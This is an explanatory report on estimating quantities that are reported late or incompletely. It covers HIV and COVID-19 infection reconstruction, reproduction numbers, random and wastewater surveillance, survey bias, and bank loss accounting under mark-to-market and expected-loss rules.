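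Like a nowcast, back-calculation misses cases that are never reported, so these figures also depended on a correction. In its statistical appendix to the workshop report, CDC assumed that reported cases made up 75% of severe illness from HIV. After subtracting deaths from the back-calculated infections, it therefore multiplied the result by 1.33.

### How treatment changed the incubation period

In mid-1987, growth in American AIDS diagnoses slowed, especially among gay and bisexual men who did not inject drugs. Fewer infections in the early 1980s could have caused this, but zidovudine (AZT), the first drug to act against HIV, had also begun to delay AIDS in people already infected. An analyst who still used the incubation period from before treatment would therefore underestimate the number of past infections.

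Karon and colleagues report that the workshop's forecasting group thought the slowdown too abrupt to come from past infections alone. This fits the mathematics, because a variable incubation period spreads the effect of even a sudden fall in infections over many years of diagnoses. Gail and colleagues estimated that treating 5,000 to 7,000 men early in 1987 could explain the slowdown. A sample of the manufacturer's records suggested that about 4,000 gay men with weakened immune systems but no AIDS had received the drug between March and September. Treatment probably contributed a good deal, although Karon and colleagues did not specify its exact share.

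Brookmeyer and Liao adapted the method by splitting the incubation period in two. The first stage ran from infection to the depletion of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the second from depletion to AIDS. In their model, treatment could slow either stage from a chosen date. The model fitted the recent diagnoses well if treatment cut the risk of progression by 65% and 10% of people in the first stage and 50% in the second had begun treatment in July 1987. Under those assumptions, the rate of new AIDS diagnoses would initially fall by about a third (50% × 65%) with no change in past infections.

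Better drugs in the 1990s further lengthened the time from infection to AIDS. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, describe how analysts then added positive HIV tests and each patient's CD4 count at diagnosis to the AIDS data. Treatment normally starts after the test, so it does not change the time from infection to HIV diagnosis. But that time depends on how often people get tested, so a testing campaign can raise diagnoses even when infections are falling.

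CD4 counts help to distinguish recent HIV infections from older ones. Suppose two cities each diagnose 100 people with HIV. In the first, most have high CD4 counts and probably caught the virus recently, while in the second, most have low counts and have probably carried it for years. More of the second city's infected people have therefore probably gone undiagnosed for a long time.

The models divide undiagnosed people into stages by CD4 count. In each period, a person in stage k has a probability d(k) of being diagnosed and, if that does not happen, a probability q(k) of moving to the next stage. If e(k, t) is the number of undiagnosed people in stage k at the end of period t, then for every stage after the first:

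e(k, t) = (1 − d(k)) × (1 − q(k)) × e(k, t − 1) + (1 − d(k − 1)) × q(k − 1) × e(k − 1, t − 1)

New infections enter at the first stage. The analyst looks for the numbers of infections and the diagnosis probabilities that best fit both the number of diagnoses and the CD4 counts. Researchers using this kind of model found that the average time to diagnosis in England and Wales shortened between 2001 and 2010, which Sun and colleagues attribute to wider testing.

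A similar analysis of men who have sex with men in England and Wales, using data up to 2015, found that infections had levelled off at about 3,000 a year. Brizzi and colleagues noticed that trends in diagnoses differed between age groups, and extended the model to estimate infections by age in case they were rising in some groups and falling in others while the total stayed level. The progression probabilities still come from outside studies, so an error in them would carry over into the estimated infections.

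### COVID-19 infections from deaths

For COVID-19, the delay was weeks rather than years. A study of Spain, *Retrospective methodology to estimate daily infections from deaths (REMEDID) in COVID-19*, used averages of 5.6 days from infection to symptoms and 14.5 days from symptoms to death, or about 20 days in total. Both periods vary between patients, and this variation matters as much as the average.

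The distributions in the Spanish study imply a standard deviation of about seven days for the whole delay. If the delay follows a gamma distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and infections rise and fall by 50% around their average in a two-week cycle, deaths rise and fall by only about 2%. With 100 deaths a day, chance alone typically moves the daily count by 10%. A reconstruction from deaths can therefore recover a long wave of infections, but it can't reliably recover a brief one.

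*Socioeconomic status determines COVID-19 incidence and related mortality in Santiago, Chile* also describes the unpenalised estimate as "typically unstable" and adds a smoothing penalty. It then divides the result by the infection-fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. Goldwasser (2026), in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, puts this rate at around 0.5% for the United States, so 100 deaths would imply 20,000 infections. If the true rate were 1%, they would imply 10,000. A constant error in this rate changes the estimated number of infections by the same factor throughout the epidemic, but does not change their timing.

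An error in the assumed average delay shifts the whole estimated infection curve earlier or later. *Machine learning mathematical models for incidence estimation during pandemics* lowered its assumed average time from infection to death from 20.1 days to 18.1 for the second wave, because hospital stays had become about two days shorter during the first. It also tested averages of 16.1 and 20.1 days. If infections are doubling weekly, a two-day shift changes the estimate for any date by about 22%.

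Infections can also be reconstructed from the share of people testing positive instead of from deaths. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* did this for England, using the time that people remain positive as the delay. The paper repeated the deconvolution for 2,000 plausible versions of the positivity curve, so that uncertainty in the test data carried through to the estimated infections. It discarded the estimates for the first few days because they were too volatile.

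### The reproduction number

Governments often judge restrictions by the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect under current conditions. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. Most methods estimate R from the renewal equation:

x(t) = R(t) × [x(t − 1) × g(1) + x(t − 2) × g(2) + …]

Here x(t) is the number of new infections on day t, and g(k) is the share of transmissions that happen k days after a person is infected. Some popular methods use reported cases instead of infections, which makes R appear to change too late and too gradually.

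The weekly example shows both errors. Suppose each person passes on the infection exactly one week after catching it, so that R is this week's infections divided by last week's. Restrictions at the start of week 5 cut R from 2 to 0.5.

| Week | New infections | True R | Diagnoses | R calculated from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 1 |
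| 7 | 10 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 |

In week 5, the restrictions seem to have failed. Readers might then credit a second measure, introduced in week 6 or 7, with a fall that had already happened. Shifting the calculated series earlier would improve the dates, but the series would still show R at 1 for one week, a value R never had. Goldwasser likewise finds that methods that ignore the delay are biased, especially around interventions.

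Constant underreporting does not affect estimates of R, because reported cases still grow at the same rate as infections. But if laboratories suddenly start detecting twice the share of infections, R calculated from cases jumps even though transmission has not changed.

Researchers can correct for the delay by estimating infections first and then the effective reproductive number, R, or by estimating both together. A worldwide COVID-19 monitoring project, described in *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, estimated infections first by smoothing and deconvolving cases, hospital admissions or deaths. It allowed the delay to change over time where individual records made this possible. The software package EpiNow2 estimates infections and R together with a Bayesian model, but a single fit can take an hour or more and the results depend on the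 chosen priors.

*Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) introduces a faster alternative called ConvRt. It first uses deconvolution to estimate infections from reported cases, then estimates the reproduction number R from those infections, with a smoothness penalty at each step. ConvRt was at least as accurate as existing methods on six simulated datasets. On real COVID-19 and influenza data, it gave similar estimates to the leading methods in a fraction of the time.

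ConvRt still needs an assumption about the newest days, so it adds a second penalty on changes in R. This penalty grows as the share of infections already reported falls. It is ten times as large for a day on which only 10% of infections would have been reported by now as for a day with complete reports. The latest estimates therefore lean towards no change in R, even if a lockdown began last week. Analysts can adjust this penalty separately from general smoothness to see which accounts of the last few days fit the data. As Goldwasser and colleagues caution, the latest case counts are usually incomplete, so an analyst working in real time also needs a nowcast.

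## What do random samples and wastewater show that case counts miss?

Nowcasts and back-calculation start from diagnosed infections or recorded deaths. Random samples and wastewater do not depend on people coming forward, so they can also reveal infections that left no record.

### How testing changes the count

Ascertainment is the share of events that are detected and recorded. For an infectious disease, it depends on who gets tested, and infected people are more likely to get tested because many have symptoms.

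Suppose 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents have COVID-19, and 1% of the uninfected residents take a test this week. If the odds of taking a test are 20 times as high for infected residents, about 17% of them take one, giving 168 positives among 1,158 tests. The true prevalence is 1%, but 14.5% of the tests are positive, and confirmed cases make up only 0.17% of the town. Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* that positive tests overestimate prevalence as a share of tests and underestimate it as a share of the population.

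If the town opens more test sites, so that 2% of uninfected residents take a test, and the odds ratio and number of infected people stay the same, positives rise 73%, from 168 to 290. That increase wrongly suggests a surge in infections, while the share of tests that are positive falls to 12.8%, which wrongly suggests a decline.

### Two random surveys in the UK

The government asked the Office for National Statistics (ONS) for an infection survey on 16 April 2020. Fieldwork began about ten days later, according to an evaluation for the ONS. Fieldworkers visited randomly chosen households every week for a month, then monthly, and took swabs whether or not anyone felt ill. From October 2020 the survey aimed to test 150,000 people in England every two weeks (*An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England*). By March 2022 it had collected 8.4 million swabs and 2.1 million blood samples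 across the UK, and the ONS had published 104 weekly bulletins.

The Office for National Statistics' *FOI Ref*, a reply to a freedom of information request, gives the survey's direct cost as £988.5 million, or less than £120 per swab. Participants received vouchers worth £50 for enrolling and, for most of the survey, £25 for each later visit.

REACT-1, the other survey, covered England only and invited different people each time from the list of patients registered with a doctor. Between 95,000 and 175,000 people returned a swab in each of 19 rounds, roughly monthly from May 2020 to March 2022. REACT-1 collected no samples during a gap between rounds that covered most of December 2020, so it missed the peak of that winter's wave.

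Both surveys measured prevalence, the share of people infected at a given time, rather than new infections. People test positive for about two weeks, so prevalence can keep rising after new infections have begun to fall. In the first half of 2021, REACT-1's results lagged confirmed cases by about a week. The surveys were better at showing how many people were infected than at giving early warning.

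In *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months*, Eales, Haw and colleagues (2023) used REACT-1 as a benchmark to estimate what proportion of infections England's mass testing had found. The proportion averaged 36% but changed considerably.

| Period | Share of infections confirmed by a test |
|---|---|
| May to December 2020 | 28% |
| December 2020 to July 2021 | 58% |
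| September 2021 to March 2022 | 34% |

Between the first two periods, cases would have doubled even if infections had stayed level. The fall in the last period was probably related to Omicron, which infected so many people that home tests ran short. Some of the change may not be real, because the calculation assumes that in every period people stay positive for 14 days on average and a swab detects 79% of infections.

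American case counts at first captured a smaller share of infections. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* estimates that share at 13% in the median state that spring, with a range from 3% to 40%, and at 22% nationally for the whole year. Unlike estimates from a random survey, these depend on an assumed fatality rate.

### When most people do not reply

Inviting households at random does not guarantee a random sample, because many don't take part. The ONS invited 1.4 million households from its address list, and 13% signed up. It reported a sign-up rate of 51% for the first phase, but those households had all taken part in earlier surveys. *External review by Patrick Sturgis*, written for the statistics regulator, put the true rate nearer 25%. REACT-1's response rate fell from 30.5% in its first round to 11.7% in the summer of 2021.

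Sturgis gives a formula for the resulting error:

bias ≈ (covariance between the trait and the chance of responding) / (average response rate)

If infected people are just as likely to respond as everyone else, the covariance is zero and a low response rate causes no bias. But if 2% of people are infected, and 10% of them respond compared with 13% of the uninfected, the survey estimates prevalence at about 1.55%. If true prevalence doubles to 4%, the estimate also doubles, to about 3.1%. Sturgis argued on similar grounds that the ONS survey could track change well even if its estimates of the level were somewhat wrong.

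REACT-1 probably underestimated prevalence. Atchison, Gilby and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias* that it had too few people from the groups with the lowest vaccination rates and the highest prevalence. Giving extra weight to respondents from those groups helps only if they resemble the people who did not reply. In a randomised trial, offering money raised response rates much more than rewording the invitations did. A £30 voucher raised the rate among people aged 18 to 22 from 3.4% to 18.2%.

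### Using a survey to correct routine tests

Even a survey of 100,000 people includes few people from any one district. If 500 people in a district return a swab and 1% of the district is infected, the survey will find about five positives, and chance will typically move that number by about two. Routine testing covers far more people in the district, but they aren't a random sample of its population.

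Nicholson and colleagues combined the two. They defined a bias parameter, δ, as the logarithm of the odds ratio in the town example (the odds of being tested if infected, divided by the odds if not). An odds ratio of 20 corresponds to a δ of about 3. REACT-1 gave the prevalence in each of England's nine regions, and routine tests gave the number of positives and negatives, so the researchers could estimate δ for each region. They then applied each region's δ to the test counts of its districts.

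The corrected figures agreed with REACT-1 results that the researchers had held back for comparison, and had narrower margins of error than REACT-1's own local estimates. The method assumes that δ is similar throughout a region and changes smoothly, so its estimates could still be wrong for a district that suddenly opened a mass testing site.

Better Statistics, a campaign group, proposed a cheaper alternative in which the ONS would measure the ratio of infections in the population to COVID-19 patients in hospital, then stop the survey and estimate infections from hospital data alone. Sturgis objected that the ratio would change, for example with a new variant, and that without the survey nobody would know. Data from England support the objection. Eales and colleagues estimated that 2.6% of infections led to hospital admission in 2020 but only 0.76% by late 2021 and early 2022, so estimates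 still based on the 2020 ratio would have missed about 70% of infections.

### Antibody tests and false positives

A swab finds only current infections. Blood tests for antibodies (serology) can also find people who have recovered, including those who fell ill before any survey began. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* estimates from 3,298 blood samples that 6.3% of people in England had caught the virus by 1 May 2020. But antibodies fade, so later surveys can miss early infections.

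When few people have had a disease, false positives can outnumber true ones. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. If the true share infected is p, the raw share of positives is:

raw = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

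p = (raw + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity, which means 1.5% of uninfected people test positive. If 3% of a sample test positive, the corrected figure is 0.015 / 0.785, or about 1.9%. If 1.5% test positive, the corrected figure is zero, because false positives alone would produce that result. If 6.3% test positive, the corrected figure is 6.1%, almost the same, because the infections that the test misses nearly balance the false positives.

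This arithmetic was central to a dispute in April 2020. *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, by Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, reported tests on 3,330 people recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements, of whom 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjustments for demographics and test errors, the first version estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had caught the virus, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. That would have meant COVID-19 was much less deadly than most epidemiologists believed.

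The estimate relied on a specificity of 99.5%, based on two false positives among 401 samples known to be negative. At that specificity, about 17 of the study's 50 positives would be false. But two in 401 is also compatible with an underlying false-positive rate of 1.8%, which would produce 60 false positives, more than all the positives the study found. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Bob Carpenter concluded that the data could not rule out a prevalence close to zero.

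The researchers then collected results for 3,324 negative samples, which again gave a specificity of 99.5%. Their revised estimate was 2.8%, with an interval from 1.3% to 4.7%. Gelman and Carpenter replied that these samples came from 13 studies whose specificities varied, so pooling them made the figure look more certain than it was. The extra samples also could not resolve another criticism, that people who suspected they had already had COVID-19 had a good reason to respond to an advertisement for a free antibody test.

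### Why 250,000 answers were worth about ten

A larger group of volunteers would not have removed that problem. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of vaccinated adults. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14. An Axios-Ipsos poll of only about 1,000 people a week overestimated it by about 4. Ipsos drew them from a panel it had recruited at random, and gave internet access to members who had none.

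The paper explains the errors with an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population, n is the number of respondents and σ is the standard deviation of the trait, about 0.5 when half of people are vaccinated. The term ρ is the correlation between having the trait and being in the sample. In a random sample with full response, ρ differs from zero only by chance and is tiny.

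With 255 million adults and 250,000 respondents, the square root is about 32. A correlation of just 0.01 then gives an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points. A random sample of ten people would typically have an error of the same size. The usual margin of error for 250,000 responses, 0.2 points, covers only chance, so it made the survey look far more accurate than it was.

Surveys in India and Germany also tended to overestimate vaccine uptake. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the Facebook survey in India typically had 25,000 responses and was 37 points too high on average, while a designed survey of 2,700 people was 14 points too high. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 German surveys differed from the official vaccination rate by more than chance could explain, and 24 of those 29 were too high.

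The Household Pulse result raises doubts about the British infection surveys, because Household Pulse also invited random addresses and had a response rate below 10%. Vaccination is probably harder to measure than infection, since people who distrust health authorities are less likely both to accept a vaccine and to answer an official survey. Infection depends less directly on such attitudes. Sturgis also cites a comparison of British household surveys in which raising the response rate from 14% to 63% changed the answers by only 1.6 points on average. But nobody could check the infection surveys against a full count, whereas Bradley and colleagues could do so for vaccines.

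### From the toilet to the published figure

Wastewater sampling doesn't depend on who responds, because infected people shed fragments of the virus whether or not they have symptoms or want a test. In *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) spent more than five years monitoring one treatment plant that serves 450,000 people around Montpellier, France. Once or twice a week, a machine at the inlet collected wastewater over 24 hours. Technicians concentrated the sample, extracted the genetic material and counted copies of a viral gene. They then multiplied the concentration of gene copies in the wastewater by the day's flow, because rain dilutes the virus.

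Most studies find that virus levels in wastewater rise before other indicators. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* reports that wastewater levels peaked an average of 5.2 days before cases. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) cites an analysis of 189 American plants in which wastewater levels led hospital admissions by 2 to 12 days. In Montpellier, they led admissions by 8 to 12 days during the pandemic.

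Wastewater does not reliably lead health indicators, though. In Montpellier, a health indicator moved before wastewater in 13.5% of the statistically significant comparisons. *Wastewater Respiratory Virus Surveillance in Remote Community, Alaska, USA, 2022–2024* records a wastewater peak eight days after the peak in clinical cases.

These figures also compare the date of the sample with the date of the test or admission, but the sample's result comes later. Suppose wastewater levels start to rise five days before cases do. If a plant takes one sample a week, the next sample comes 3.5 days later on average, and the laboratory needs perhaps two more days, so the result arrives half a day after cases begin to rise. If clinical tests also take two days to report, the wastewater result still arrives a day and a half before the first reports of rising cases.

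Actual delays can be shorter or much longer. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 at Long-Term Care Facilities* reports median turnaround times of 26 to 37 hours for midweek samples but 74 hours for Friday samples, because the laboratory closed at weekends. In Virginia, 23 of 36 plants took only one sample a week, and results sometimes came one or two weeks late.

One high reading may also be noise. Norway's pilot programme detected a new wave in autumn 2022 before it appeared in clinical indicators, but *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* describes weekly fluctuations that officials could not interpret at the time. Waiting a week for a second sample would use up any of the shorter lead times. Interpretation is easier in retrospect, because researchers can smooth each reading using later samples.

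Wastewater's lead also depends on clinical testing. *Estimating the COVID-19 prevalence from wastewater* estimates that the lead is probably less than a week and finds no significant advantage over rapid tests. *Application of machine learning for multi-community COVID-19 outbreak predictions with wastewater surveillance* reports that the lead tends to be longer where tests are scarce.

Estimating the number of infections from viral load also requires an assumption about how much virus each infected person sheds. Liabeuf and colleagues cite a model in which people infected with Omicron shed 50% to 60% less than people with earlier variants. If so, the old conversion would have missed at least half of Omicron infections. A random survey can reveal such a change in shedding.

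### Emergency departments and Google searches

Syndromic surveillance counts symptoms rather than confirmed diagnoses, so it doesn't have to wait for laboratory results. France collects data on 96% of its emergency department activity. In Montpellier, emergency procedures for suspected COVID-19 tracked wastewater measurements more closely during the pandemic than confirmed cases did, probably because testing rules kept changing. The number of these procedures also tended to rise before confirmed cases did. Influenza and other viruses cause similar symptoms, but wastewater can help show which virus is responsible.

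Google Flu Trends was meant to be faster still. It used web searches to estimate doctor visits for influenza-like illness. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) screened 50 million common search terms and kept the 45 that best matched past CDC figures. Their estimates lagged by about a day, compared with one to two weeks for the CDC's, and closely matched the CDC's figures in the first tests.

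The system then underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, and Google revised it. In the winter of 2012–13, the revised system gave more than double the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. There were so many candidate search terms that some, such as those about high school basketball, matched past flu seasons only because they were popular in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which altered what people typed even when their health had not changed.

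A simple projection from the CDC's late reports would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends, whose average error was more than 50% larger. But combining the two gave an error about a quarter lower than the CDC projection alone, so the searches did contain useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Does wastewater improve forecasts?

Wastewater data should likewise be judged by whether forecasts that include it beat forecasts from past admissions alone. Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, found that wastewater led admissions by up to eight days, but that adding it to the models brought no significant improvement. The best model used only past admissions, and its forecasts a week ahead were off by 4.8% on average. However, the test was retrospective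 and probably gave that model complete admissions data, which forecasters working in real time did not have.

The results from Virginia are more favourable. In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) refitted their model every week because the relationship between wastewater and admissions kept changing. During surges, its 95% intervals for admissions four weeks ahead contained the outcome 66% of the time, compared with 43% for a standard model without wastewater. It still beat the standard model when the researchers simulated delays of one or two weeks in the wastewater data. But adding wastewater to the standard model raised its coverage only from 43% to 44%, so some of the gain may have come from the new model's design.

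*Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* found that wastewater data improved forecasts in New York, while case counts became less useful after home testing spread in August 2021. A 2026 review, *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, describes a system that beat a naive forecast by 21% at one site and by almost nothing at another. Wastewater data seem to help most when clinical data are late or incomplete, or when an epidemic is changing direction.

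The random surveys that could calibrate wastewater data have largely ended. REACT-1 took its last samples in March 2022, and UKHSA, the UK's health security agency, paused the ONS survey a year later. A smaller study using home tests ran in the winter of 2023–24. Wastewater programmes have lasted longer and broadened. Germany's had up to 168 sites in 2024, when it added influenza and respiratory syncytial virus. Liabeuf and colleagues, whose Montpellier data run to November 2025, recommend making such monitoring permanent. But if a new variant changes how much virus people shed, a country without a random survey will struggle to tell that from a change in infections.

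## When do accounting rules make a bank show a loss?

Infections appear late in case counts because symptoms take time to develop, and clinics and laboratories take time to identify and report cases. When a bank's assets lose value, much of the delay in reporting the loss comes from accounting rules. Under these rules, two banks can hold the same bond through the same fall in price and report different profits for the quarter.

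### One bond, three treatments

A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, which it owes mostly to depositors. The difference is its equity, which belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million and owes $900 million. Its equity is $100 million, and it becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than a tenth of their value.

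Whether a bank shows a loss depends on how it values its assets. An asset's book value is its value in the bank's accounts. Under mark-to-market accounting, also called fair-value accounting, book value is the current market price. Under historical cost accounting, it is what the bank paid, adjusted only under set rules, for example when a borrower stops paying. Banks use both methods side by side.

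Suppose the bank's assets include $200 million of ten-year government bonds, bought at face value when such bonds paid 3% a year. The market rate then jumps to 5%. Nobody will now pay full price for a 3% bond, and each $100 of face value is worth only:

3/1.05 + 3/1.05² + … + 3/1.05¹⁰ + 100/1.05¹⁰ = $84.56

The bonds have lost $30.9 million, almost a third of the bank's equity. What the accounts show depends on what the bank said it meant to do with them. Bonds for short-term dealing are "trading" assets, bonds it might sell at some point are "available for sale", and bonds it intends to keep until repayment are "held to maturity". Ignoring tax, the results are:

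| Treatment | Effect on profit | Equity in the accounts | Where the loss appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | −$30.9 million | $69.1 million | Profit |
| Available for sale | None | $69.1 million | A separate line within equity |
| Held to maturity | None | $100 million | A footnote giving the market value |

The separate line is accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI). In 2023, American rules let all but the largest banks leave AOCI out of regulatory capital, the capital that supervisors measure. A loss on bonds available for sale could therefore reduce a bank's equity without reducing its regulatory capital.

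Held-to-maturity accounting spreads the loss over ten years of lower income. The argument for this treatment is that the bank will get its $200 million back if it waits ten years. Until then, however, it earns 3% on money that could earn 5%, forgoing $4 million a year. At a 5% interest rate, those ten annual amounts are worth $30.9 million today, which equals the fall in price.

A bank can carry bonds at amortised cost instead of market value only while it can keep them. If depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell some of the bonds, it must immediately deduct the loss on those bonds from its profit. The sale can also cast doubt on whether the bank intends to keep the rest, and the bank may then have to value those at market prices.

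### From incurred to expected losses on loans

Most loans have no market price, so banks generally carry them at cost minus an allowance for bad debts. Until recently, a bank could add to the allowance only for incurred losses, where there was evidence that something had already gone wrong. Losses it expected from future events did not count, however likely they were.

After the financial crisis of 2008, accounting bodies replaced this rule with expected-loss rules. IFRS 9, the international standard, took effect in 2018. The American standard, known as CECL (current expected credit losses), applied to large listed banks from 2020 and to the rest by 2023. Both require a forecast, which banks commonly calculate as:

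expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

Under CECL, a bank counts expected losses over the whole life of a loan from the day it makes the loan. Under IFRS 9, the bank initially counts only expected losses from defaults in the next 12 months, and switches to expected lifetime losses once the risk of default has increased significantly.

Suppose a bank makes $100 million of five-year loans, repayable at the end. It expects 1% of the remaining borrowers to default each year and to lose 40% of what each of them owes. Soon afterwards, the economy weakens and the bank raises its default forecast to 3% a year, although every borrower is still paying. Without discounting, the allowances are:

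| Situation | Incurred loss | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans just made | 0 | $0.4 million | $2.0 million |
| Forecast worsens, bank judges the increase in risk not significant | 0 | $1.2 million | $5.7 million |
| Forecast worsens, bank judges the increase significant | 0 | $5.7 million | $5.7 million |

Under IFRS 9, a bank's judgement that risk has increased significantly makes the allowance almost five times as large and affects when the loss appears. For the office loan described earlier, a bank could recognise the higher risk when the tenant left, 14 months before the old rule produced a loss. It could also wait until the first missed payment was 30 days late, when IFRS 9 presumes a significant increase in risk. That would be only six months ahead of the old rule.

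Banks also choose the economic forecasts, the weight given to a bad scenario and the estimated value of the building. Because the new rules bring forward only the losses that a bank expects, even an honest bank will be late to show a loss if its forecast misses the recession.

### The dispute over market values

Marking everything to market would leave less room for such judgements. Supporters argue that investors, depositors and supervisors can react to a loss only if they can see it, and that historical cost lets managers choose which results to show. Suppose a bank paid $100 for each of two bonds, and one is now worth $110 and the other $90. The bank can report a $10 profit by selling the first and keeping the second at cost, even though the two bonds together are worth the $200 it paid.

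Plantin, Sapra and Shin (2008) accept this criticism of historical cost in *Marking-to-Market*. In their model, historical cost leads managers who care about the next set of accounts to sell good assets just to book the gain. But market-value accounting creates another reason to sell. A manager who expects other banks to sell also expects the price to fall, which would reduce the reported value of the manager's own holdings. Selling first avoids that loss but pushes the price down further for everyone else. The damage is worst for assets that are long-lived, hard to sell and first in line for repayment, as many bank loans are.

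This feedback can be large. If each 1% fall in price leads banks to sell enough to lower it by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 4% becomes 4 + 2 + 1 + …, or 8% in total. If each 1% fall led to a further fall of 1% or more, the sales would not die out.

Allen and Carletti (2008) argue in *Mark-to-market accounting and liquidity pricing* that, in a crisis, an asset's price may depend on how much cash buyers have rather than on what the asset will earn. Suppose an asset will certainly pay $100 next year, but buyers can raise only $70 today. A bank that holds the asset and owes $90 next year can pay in full. But if the asset is valued at its market price of $70, the bank is insolvent today, and supervisors may close it. In the paper's model, insurers short of cash sell assets that banks also hold, and the lower price can make sound banks look insolvent, though they would survive under historical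 cost accounting.

These models describe what could happen. Laux and Leuz (2010), in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, looked for signs that it had happened in 2008 and found few. Loans were the largest part of most banks' assets, and banks carried them mainly at cost. Losses on debt securities available for sale generally did not reduce American banks' regulatory capital, so those losses gave banks little reason to sell the securities. Where trading had largely stopped, the rules allowed banks to value assets with their own models instead of distressed prices. Laux and Leuz thought it unlikely that fair-value accounting had made the crisis much worse, though they called for more research.

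They also found more signs that values were too high than too low. Merrill Lynch, for example, carried a set of mortgage-linked securities at $11.1 billion at the end of June 2008 and agreed a month later to sell them for $6.7 billion. The sale price may have been depressed, but market-value rules had clearly not pushed the June figure below what a buyer would pay.

### Choosing when to show a loss

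Huizinga and Laeven (2012), in *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis*, found that American banks had used their discretion to delay reporting losses. Their books overstated real-estate assets relative to market values, especially during the mortgage crisis. Allen and Carletti's argument could explain part of that gap, since market prices may have been too low. But it does not explain why banks with large holdings of mortgage-backed securities set aside less for bad loans, or why distressed banks classified such securities in ways that made their books look better.

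*Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) concludes that banks concealed credit losses on property by extending loans, and that the practice was more common among banks at higher risk of insolvency and those under lenient state oversight. This conclusion need not conflict with Glancy's finding that large banks extended loans at a fairly normal rate, because concealment by weaker banks could fail to be visible in the total.

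A bank may also have to show a loss when it decides to sell loans it had planned to keep. *NJ bank's losses to mushroom as loan cleanup accelerates* (Reosti, 2026) reports that BCB Bancorp, a New Jersey bank, warned it could lose up to $136 million in the third quarter of 2026 after its new chief executive decided to sell hundreds of millions of dollars of troubled loans at a discount. Under American rules, a bank records a loan it means to keep at cost minus the allowance, but once it decides to sell, it can't record the loan at more than market value. The decision did not make the borrowers any less able to repay. Some of the loss may be the buyers' profit margin, so the loss alone does not show that the old figures were wrong.

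### Revaluing American banks from outside

Supervisors can inspect a bank's loans one by one in an asset quality review, but outsiders have to work from published data. In March 2023, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues used such data in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* to estimate what the assets of the whole American banking system would be worth at market prices. The Federal Reserve had raised its main interest rate from 0.08% to 4.57% in a year, and long-term bond prices had fallen sharply. When rates surged in an earlier period, losses on fixed-rate mortgages brought down nearly a third of America's savings and loan associations.

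The researchers began with the reports that every insured bank filed with regulators for the first quarter of 2022. These reports group loans and securities by the time left until repayment or the next interest rate change. Using these groups, the researchers could revalue about 72% of the banking system's $24 trillion in assets, and they left the rest unchanged.

Next they measured how far market prices had fallen for each band by the first quarter of 2023, using funds and indices that track government bonds. Treasuries with 10 to 20 years until maturity had lost about 25%, and those with more than 20 years about 30%. Mortgages behave differently because homeowners can repay early, so they calculated a multiplier, m, by dividing the price change of a fund of mortgage-backed securities by that of a Treasury index.

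Finally, they added up the losses across the bands:

loss = sum over bands of [m × (mortgages + mortgage-backed securities) + other loans and securities] × fall in Treasury price

For example, if m were 1.1 and Treasuries in one band had fallen by 20%, $100 million of mortgages in that band would lose $22 million and $100 million of business loans would lose $20 million. The estimated market value of a bank's assets is their reported value minus the total loss.

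The banking system's assets were worth an estimated $2.2 trillion less than their book value, a gap equal to 96% of the equity banks held before rates rose. The average bank's assets had lost 10% of their value, and those of the worst-hit 5% of banks had lost about 20%.

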